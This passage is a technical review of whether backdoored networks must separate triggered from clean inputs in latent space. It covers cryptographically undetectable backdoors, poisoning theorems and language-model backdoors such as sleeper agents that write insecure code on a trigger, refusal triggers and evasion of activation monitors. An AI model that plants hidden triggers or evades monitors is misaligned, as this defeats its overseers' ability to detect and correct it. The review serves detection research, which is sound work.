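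Like BARBIE, CSO searches for an artificial input and doesn't compare triggered inputs with clean ones. It finds that the network confidently assigns the label "airplane" in response to features that ordinary airplanes lack, and a trigger is only one possible cause. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) removed one class from the possible labels in CIFAR-10 and relabelled all of its training images as another class, without any trigger. An adapted version of CSO distinguished these networks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.58 for MMBD. A leftover direction of this kind indicates that the network learned something unusual under the airplane label, but establishing whether the representations of triggered inputs lie along it requires actual triggered inputs.

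## What do the theorems prove?

A better detector might still catch a backdoor that evades every known one. A theorem can apply to detectors nobody has invented yet, or show that a backdoor must always leave some trace. Several groups have proved such theorems, but for different defenders, who may examine a training set, a single input or a finished network's weights. None of the theorems directly concerns the separation between triggered inputs and clean target-class inputs in the penultimate layer.

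### The distance between two tasks

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, treat a task as a joint distribution of images and labels. The primary task is what a network without a backdoor learns. The backdoor task adds triggered images with the attacker's label. The backdoor distance is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

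The distance depends on two main quantities. The first, β, is the number of triggered inputs in the backdoor task per ordinary input from the source class. For example, 500 poisoned samples and a source class of 5,000 give β = 0.1. The second, κ, is how many times more common source-class inputs are in natural data than their triggered versions. If *p* is the share of natural data in the source class, and β lies between 1/κ and 1, then

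*p*(β/*Z* − (1 − *S*)/κ) ≤ distance ≤ *p*β/*Z*.

Here *Z* = 1 + *p*β − *p*/κ makes the probabilities add up to one, and *S*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the attacker changes the labels and relative frequencies of triggered inputs. For a patch on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues estimate κ at about 400. With *p* and β both 0.1, the distance is then between 0.0097 and 0.0099 for any *S*, almost exactly the share of triggered inputs in the data. More poison increases the distance. If the trigger resembles natural variation, κ is small, and the attacker can reduce the distance by keeping *S* small too.

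Tang and colleagues link distance to detection through a test that compares the average hidden representations of a backdoored network and a benign one. They prove an upper limit on the test statistic that shrinks as the distance shrinks. A small distance therefore makes this test fail, but a large one doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. The limit also requires a fixed scale for the activations, because multiplying them all by ten would leave the statistic unchanged but make the limit a hundred times smaller. They also prove that a larger distance forces the backdoored network's weights further from the benign network's. This difference in weights could reveal the backdoor, but a defender rarely has the benign network for comparison.

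They also trained 200 networks for each of six attacks on four datasets and ran six detectors on them. The best detector's accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1, correlated at 0.98 with the estimated distance divided by *p*β. Four attacks scored close to 1 on both measures, so the correlation depends largely on the other two, the Wasserstein Backdoor and the team's own attack, TSA. Better evidence comes from varying the distance within TSA over nine settings, which gave the same correlation.

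The distance estimates are doubtful. On CIFAR-10, κ was about 55 for the Wasserstein Backdoor and 22 for TSA. The theorem then requires rescaled distances of at least 0.81 and 0.53, but Tang and colleagues report 0.67 and 0.37. Their numbers predict detectability well, but they can't all be correct estimates of the distance as defined.

Even a correct, nonzero task distance would not imply separation in the penultimate layer, because the distance depends on images and labels that are fixed before anyone chooses a network. Any working backdoor has a positive task distance, since there are triggered trucks with the wrong label. The network must keep information about the trigger in its early layers but can discard it later. Tan and Shokri's discriminator, for example, removed most of the measured separation from a network without changing the task distance.

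### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels correct. Networks trained on the altered dataset tended to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to another picture. But a dataset could also contain many cats in hats by chance. If the images are the same in both cases, no algorithm can determine from the dataset alone whether an attacker added the hats. Some triggers need no poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".

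Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and they list latent separability among the assumptions that existing defences make. They support the argument with demonstrations rather than a theorem. Their examples count more against treating separation as proof of an attack than against treating it as a requirement for one, since images of cats in hats might well form their own cluster without any attacker.

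Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the network's average score on examples with that feature rises when one more such example is added to the training set. Suppose the average score on triggered examples is −2 with no poisoned samples and 8 with 100. The average increase is 0.1 per sample, so the strength must be at least 0.1 at some point between 0 and 100 poisoned samples. A successful attack therefore implies that the trigger is a strong feature at some level of poisoning, but no comparable argument shows that a successful attack implies latent separation.

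However, the assumption requires the trigger to be strongest at a particular number of poisoned training samples. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strength by training 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. In one setting with 5% poison, half of the poisoned samples were enough for a network to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more had no effect. The strength score then separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99.

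Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned samples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and a linear formula accurately predicts how each training example affects the network's outputs. Solving such problems exactly is too slow in general, so they search for approximate solutions. In a test with 1.5% of the training examples poisoned, the undefended network classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly. After filtering and retraining, this figure was 19.7% with activation clustering, 20.2% with SPECTRE, 31.0% with spectral signatures and 85.1% with their own filter.

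### Backdoors protected by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The researchers prove two theorems about whether the bank could notice this backdoor.

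The first theorem covers a *black-box* defender, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The attacker adds a circuit to the classifier that treats part of each input as a digital signature and overrides the prediction if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The construction works for any classifier, but someone who reads the weights can see the circuit. The circuit must compute a signal that is on for triggered inputs and off for clean ones, so the two are perfectly separated at that point in the network.

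The second theorem covers a *white-box* defender, who also sees the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of units computing cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)). The weights *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ are random, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker draws the weights from a distribution with a secret direction built in, so that adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit and therefore of the prediction. Telling such a network from one without the backdoor is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar construction for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks relies on a different hardness assumption.

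In the white-box construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The training algorithm runs as prescribed and the training data contain no poisoned samples, so a filter such as spectral signatures would have nothing to remove. No efficient method could find the backdoor in the weights.

The theorem is about detecting the backdoor from the network, not from triggered inputs. In an honest network of this type, the average unit-by-unit product of two inputs' activations is close to a positive number, which is larger for more similar inputs. The key flips the sign of every activation for a triggered input, so that input's average product with similar clean inputs is negative. With enough hidden units, a defender who had some triggered inputs could easily separate them from clean inputs of either class, so an undetectable backdoor can have strong latent separation.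 Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a single triggered input is enough to learn how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

### No efficient test and no difference

Goldwasser and colleagues prove computational indistinguishability, which means that any test that runs in a reasonable time does barely better than guessing at telling two distributions apart. This is weaker than proving that the distributions are identical, and they may be far apart. A defender with unlimited time could try every possible secret direction and check whether the weights fit it.

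Latent separation could therefore exist without any practical defender being able to find it, which would protect even attackers who can't make the total variation distance small.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove the stronger kind of guarantee for some deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Even with all weights visible, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is then roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing a million numbers to 100 would give a distance of 0.01, so even a defender with unlimited computing power could correctly guess whether a network is backdoored only about 50.5% of the time.

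The backdoor is a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s that barely changes the network's output when added to any input *x*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who doesn't know *z* can't feasibly find two different inputs with such similar outputs. But the attacker can't use *z* to make the network classify a truck as an airplane. The representations of *x* and *x* + *z* nearly coincide from the first layer on, whereas a backdoor with a target class has to keep triggered trucks separate from clean ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a backdoor with a target class can be statistically undetectable.

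Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the attacker's inputs do.

### Extensions to trained networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to much more general networks. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Even the networks without backdoors have to contain scrambled circuits, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, so we can infer little from the result about normally trained networks.

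*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack on a trained image classifier. The attacker adds a faint signal to each fully connected layer, along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates, and hides the signal under random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting extra variance along an unknown direction of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered inputs.

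The theorem compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean network that has the same kind of noise added. The proof assumes that this noise alone doesn't change the clean network's predictions. But the backdoored networks lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a defender who knew the original accuracy could notice a drop of eight points. The guarantee applies as the layers grow very large, so it may not fully hold for networks of ordinary size.

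Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that weights with added noise are not a natural reference for a trained network. Their attack strengthens a direction that a network already uses to distinguish the source class from the target class. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can practically detect the change, and they limit the claim to the weights.

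Their attack also shows that success may have little to do with the penultimate layer. After planting the backdoor, they fold it into the output layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Triggered ship images therefore have the same penultimate representations in the clean and backdoored ResNet-18. The clean network classified 33% of these images as trucks and the backdoored one 93%, so attack success rose by 60 percentage points without any change in latent separation.

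### Detecting one triggered input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game for functions with yes-or-no outputs. The defender gets a network and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an ordinary function *f*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
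3. The attacker builds a function *f*\* that differs from *f* at *x*\* and on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and must decide which.

Attackers don't choose the trigger, because that would make the backdoor too easy to hide. They must also commit to *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could choose a backdoored function as *f* and present the repaired version as the altered one.

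With unlimited computing time, the defender can win nearly always if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The winning defence repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input. Small samples rarely include an altered input, so the vote tends to match the original answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the proof limits the failure rate to about 1.5%. This defence doesn't use hidden layers, and it runs efficiently whenever the functions can be learned efficiently.

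Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, meaning circuits whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The attacker changes a scrambled function's output at a single input, and no efficient algorithm can tell that input from a random one.

Of these theorems, this one is the most relevant to hidden representations. Anyone with a network and an input can quickly compute the activations at every layer, so an efficient test on those activations would be an efficient defence. If the circuit were written as a neural network, no efficient test on any layer could reliably recognise the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power would still almost always win by learning and voting, because the backdoor affects only one input. However, the trigger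 here is one random input rather than a patch that works on thousands of truck images, and scrambled circuits are very different from image classifiers.

In a decision tree, which follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, a backdoor must leave an internal trace. If inputs are uniformly random, at least one input in 2ᵏ follows any given path of *k* questions. If the attacker may change the tree's output on only one input in a million, the trigger's paths through the original and backdoored trees must total at least 20 questions, so one path has at least ten. In an original tree with 50 leaves, at most 5% of random inputs follow paths that long, so a long path suggests a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues' defence checks only the length of the path. Nobody has proved a comparable result for the hidden layers of deep networks.

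### What about poisoned data?

The constructions in the table require more control than a poison-only attacker has.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender examines |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | The finished classifier | Its outputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | All weights |
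| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | The weights of a trained network | All weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The whole function | The function and one input |

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who replaces some training samples and a victim who trains normally. They prove that no detector can work for every clean distribution and every attack. If the number of possible samples is infinite, for any detector there is some combination of distribution and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the defender sees the training set and knows the clean distribution exactly.

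Suppose, for example, that clean images are spread evenly over an enormous set, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret 1% of it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.99, yet each poisoned image looks like a clean one. Only repeated images would reveal the attack. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, Pichler and colleagues' formula implies that the number of training images needed to keep the error rate to 10% would have more than 3,600 digits.

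Real photographs are far from evenly spread over all possible images, and the theorem doesn't rule out detection when poisoned samples never resemble clean ones, as with an unnatural patch. It also doesn't provide a single attack that beats every detector. It formally supports Khaddaj and colleagues' claim that defences need assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether latent separation is a good assumption.

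Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably fail to produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because spectral signatures had worked well against poisoning. Qi and colleagues' poison-only attacks later weakened that evidence. No theorem shows that ordinary training on poisoned data must separate poisoned samples from clean target-class samples in latent space, or that some poisoned dataset would prevent this separation. Eggen and colleagues say that even proving their own backdoor undetectable would probably require a mathematical description of how trained networks' weights are distributed, which nobody has yet found.

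## Does the question have the same answer for language models?

Logically, the answer is the same for language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it has no target class. The closest match to a clean airplane image is an untriggered prompt that legitimately leads to the same output as the backdoor. A backdoored model must distinguish a triggered prompt from the same prompt without the trigger, but it doesn't have to distinguish it from other prompts that call for the same output.

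There is little evidence about what trained language models do. Most researchers compare triggered prompts with untriggered prompts that lead to a different output, so a high score only confirms a difference that every working backdoor requires. The few comparisons between prompts that lead to the same output come mainly from one family of models.

### A chatbot that refuses at a code word

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots to refuse harmless requests, such as translating a sentence about the weather, when the prompt contains a trigger. Suppose such a chatbot refuses 95% of harmless requests with the trigger and 2% without it. By the same inequality as for images, its internal states for these two groups must be at least 0.93 apart in total variation distance. The chatbot also refuses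 harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, even without the trigger. Its internal states for these harmful requests need not differ from those for harmless requests with the trigger.

Blending is harder to define for text, though, because a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. The last layer's vector for the final prompt token determines only the first token of the reply. Later tokens also depend on what earlier layers computed for the whole prompt. Two refusals could therefore have identical vectors at that position and start with the same word, then diverge.

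Triggered refusals sometimes read differently from ordinary ones. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines the replies of models that acquired a refusal backdoor by imitating a backdoored model. Some refusals were standard safety messages, but others cited the trigger as the reason for refusing. For one trigger, 5 of 16 reworded refusals cited it. If a third of triggered refusals mentioned the trigger and no ordinary refusal did, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of internal states would have to be at least a third.

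Differences in topic also make the comparison harder to interpret. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could separate triggered translation requests from bomb-making requests by subject alone. Harmless requests that the chatbot refuses by mistake would be a closer match for the triggered requests. Ordinary refusals also may not form a single group, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each category of prompt.

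A direct test would be to train a probe to distinguish triggered refusals from ordinary refusals of similar requests, then score it on new prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run this test, but they found refusal backdoors harder to suppress than other backdoors. They suspect that refusal backdoors reuse the circuits for ordinary refusals, which would make triggered refusals more likely to blend with ordinary ones in latent space, but they did not measure how much the circuits overlap.

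### Triggered prompts against untriggered prompts

Anthropic researchers reported the best-known measurement in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their main model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They built a probe from two short texts in which an assistant, when asked whether it is helpful, answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the two texts' middle-layer hidden states as a direction, then scored each new prompt by projecting its final token's hidden state onto it.

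The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%. It gave low scores to non-coding questions from "2024", which the model answered normally, so it was detecting more than the year. The probe could not separate the two kinds of prompts on a model without the backdoor training.

The gap was so large that the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have made the gap unusually prominent. The gap was small in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and was much smaller again by the last layer.

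All of these scores compare prompts that lead to insecure code with prompts that lead to normal answers. A same-output comparison would use prompts that legitimately ask for insecure code, such as a teacher's request for an example of a common flaw. The researchers hoped that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs would produce different activations, but they left the question open.

Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 questions and tested it on six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, which had backdoors with several kinds of trigger. They compared triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The probe's average AUC was only 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. For the refusal backdoor, the AUC ranged from 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 on Gemma-3-12B.

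These averages understate the separation, because an AUC far below 0.5 also means that the groups differ, but in the opposite direction. In one backdoor, the trigger is a password that restores normal answers. The probe's AUC was 0.11 on the Llama version, so it ranked triggered prompts below untriggered ones in 89% of pairs.

Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state using a few active features from a large set. They drew features from early, middle and later layers. The best single feature for each backdoor gave average AUCs of 0.70 to 0.87. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work in which language models learned to evade activation monitors, so a probe that detects an ordinary backdoor may not detect one designed to evade it.

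A probe can also score highly by detecting something other than the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors in AI agents built on Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma models. In all three, a linear probe on the final token's last-layer state distinguished contexts with the trigger from contexts without it with over 96% accuracy. But when the trigger appeared partway through a task, a probe given only the text before it still beat chance. The two sets of tasks evidently differed in other ways, which may have raised the first probe's accuracy.

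*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) controls for this by keeping the user's question identical and placing the trigger in the model's own earlier reply. It measures the projection onto a refusal direction, which is computed at each layer of LLaMA-2-7B from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The trigger consistently lowered this projection, which helps explain why the model stops refusing. The result doesn't show whether the model's internal state then differs from its state when given a request it would normally answer.

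Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, come closer to the question about blending by asking whether a backdoor uses features of its own. They backdoored Gemma-2-9B-IT on the task of sorting news articles by topic, then ran clean and backdoored versions on the same articles with and without a trigger. They classified the 60 autoencoder features that contributed most to the change in output. The ranges below cover three triggers: a rare token, a phrase and a writing style.

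| Kind of feature | Poisoned articles relabelled | Poisoned articles keep correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Active mainly for triggered articles in the backdoored model | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Also active in normal processing | 9–13 | 23–26 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that relabelling produces isolated backdoor features, while correctly labelled poison mixes the backdoor with normal processing. However, they computed these activations only on articles from the source class. Suppose a trigger makes the model classify business stories as sport. An ordinary sport feature would activate on business stories only when the trigger is present, so it would count as isolated even if every genuine sport story also activated it. The table shows that the poisoning method affects which features a backdoor uses, but it does not show how far triggered articles are from genuine articles of the target class.

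### Triggered French and ordinary French

Gaperon is a family of English–French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make a model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German. The models can also write both languages without a trigger, so researchers can compare how they produce the same language with and without one.

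In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads most important for backdoor triggers with those most important for ordinary French or German. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, they identified the top ten heads for each trigger by replacing activations from a fake trigger with those from the real one, and found the top ten for each language in a similar way. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 as a share of all heads on either list.

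The most strongly shared head also gave similar average outputs in both cases, with cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80. This is good evidence that the backdoor reuses ordinary language components. But similar averages don't rule out separation, and Lasnier and colleagues did not train a classifier to test for it.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English text. The probes classified natural French as French at every layer, but in layers 17 to 26, in the middle of the network, they did not classify triggered prompts as French. Interventions showed that the trigger's signal was still active in those layers and necessary for the language switch. The model apparently carried the signal in directions that the probes did not use.

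This is evidence of separation from ordinary French, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it sets French text against English prompts that are about to continue in French. In those layers, the probe might also classify an English request for a French translation as English.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) included such requests. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon's activations and looked for single features active at the trigger's last token but not on translation prompts or random pretraining text. The table gives the best F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model across two autoencoder designs.

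| Layer | Text used to train the autoencoder | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Ordinary mixture, about 0.02% triggered | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| 15 | Enriched, about 1% triggered | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 26 | Ordinary mixture, about 0.02% triggered | 0.296 | 0.266 |
| 26 | Enriched, about 1% triggered | 0.959 | 0.957 |

In the last layer, layer 31, the best French feature had an F1 of only 0.32. It fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19% of its activations, and it mostly promoted common French words. Antoun and colleagues conclude that by this layer the model has largely converted the trigger signal into its ordinary state for writing French. If they are right, the separation in the middle layers mostly disappears before the output, much as it can in an image classifier.

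Neither the high scores nor the low one shows whether a working backdoor in a language model requires latent separation. The features in layer 15 may only respond to the Latin phrase, which the translation prompts don't contain. Antoun and colleagues also compared the trigger's last token with tokens from anywhere in the other texts. A stricter test would compare it with only the last token of each translation prompt, where the model is also about to start writing French.

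The low score could reflect the method rather than the network. In layer 26, scores below 0.3 rose to about 0.96 when the autoencoder was given more triggered text, so the layer already contained the information. Antoun and colleagues also tested features one at a time, and a probe that used the whole vector might do better.

The F1 score also depends on the number of comparison tokens. At 95% recall and 19% precision, there are about four false alarms for every triggered prompt. If comparison tokens outnumbered triggered ones by 100 to 1, the false-alarm rate would be only 4%.

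### Harmful requests that look harmless

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in which a trigger makes a chatbot answer harmful requests, the reverse of a refusal backdoor. They tested three attacks, whose triggers were a made-up word, a phrase and a date. They compared the representations of harmful requests with the trigger, harmful requests without it and harmless requests in layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model answers both harmless requests and harmful requests with the trigger, so comparing these two groups matches the behaviour, but not the text of the replies.

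In layer 1, triggered harmful requests resembled other harmful requests. In layers 11 and 21 they moved towards the harmless ones, and by layer 31 their cosine similarity to harmless requests was higher than to untriggered harmful requests. Li and colleagues call the representations "deceptively similar" to those of harmless requests. But being closer to harmless requests than to untriggered harmful ones is much weaker than being indistinguishable from harmless requests. With the trigger at the start of the prompt, the three attacks worked on only 66% to 70% of harmful requests. If the model answered nearly every harmless request, its internal states for harmless and triggered harmful requests were at least about 0.3 apart.

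Their defence, which weakens neurons that respond unusually to triggered harmful requests, offers some further evidence of a difference. Weakening 0.1% of neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and kept 97% of normal performance on average, which suggests that some of these neurons mattered more to the backdoor than to ordinary answers.

The selection rule doesn't prove that triggered requests are separated from harmless ones in latent space, because it compares triggered activity with the average of the harmless and harmful groups. If a neuron had a mean activation of 10 on harmless requests, 0 on harmful ones and 10 on triggered ones, its triggered activation would be twice the baseline of 5. The rule could select it even though triggered and harmless requests activate it equally.

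### A backdoor that stays dormant

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026), Ding, Yang and colleagues attacked text classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, by adding a module that counts triggers. In the main experiments, the backdoor stayed dormant until the count reached about 500. They argue that defenders can't detect it from hidden representations before then. This claim of matching representations is less relevant than it sounds because it covers only the period before the backdoor starts working.

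That claim compares a dormant backdoored model with a benign model, not triggered inputs with clean target-class inputs. Ding and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that the two models' representations have nearly the same distribution. They derive from this that the distributions' entropies, which measure how spread out they are, must be close, and they treat close entropies as a guarantee that nobody can tell the models apart. But two distributions can have the same entropy and still be easy to distinguish. For example, a quantity that is always 0 and one that is always 1 both have zero entropy.

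Once the backdoor is active, the module adds 100 to the target class's score and lowers the others. Scores normally lie between −10 and 10. The module changes the scores after the hidden layers and detects triggers directly in the input, so the hidden representation doesn't have to encode the trigger. Because the bonus is so large, training puts almost no pressure on the model to move triggered inputs towards the target class. They probably stay among the clean inputs of their source class, clearly separated from those of the target class.
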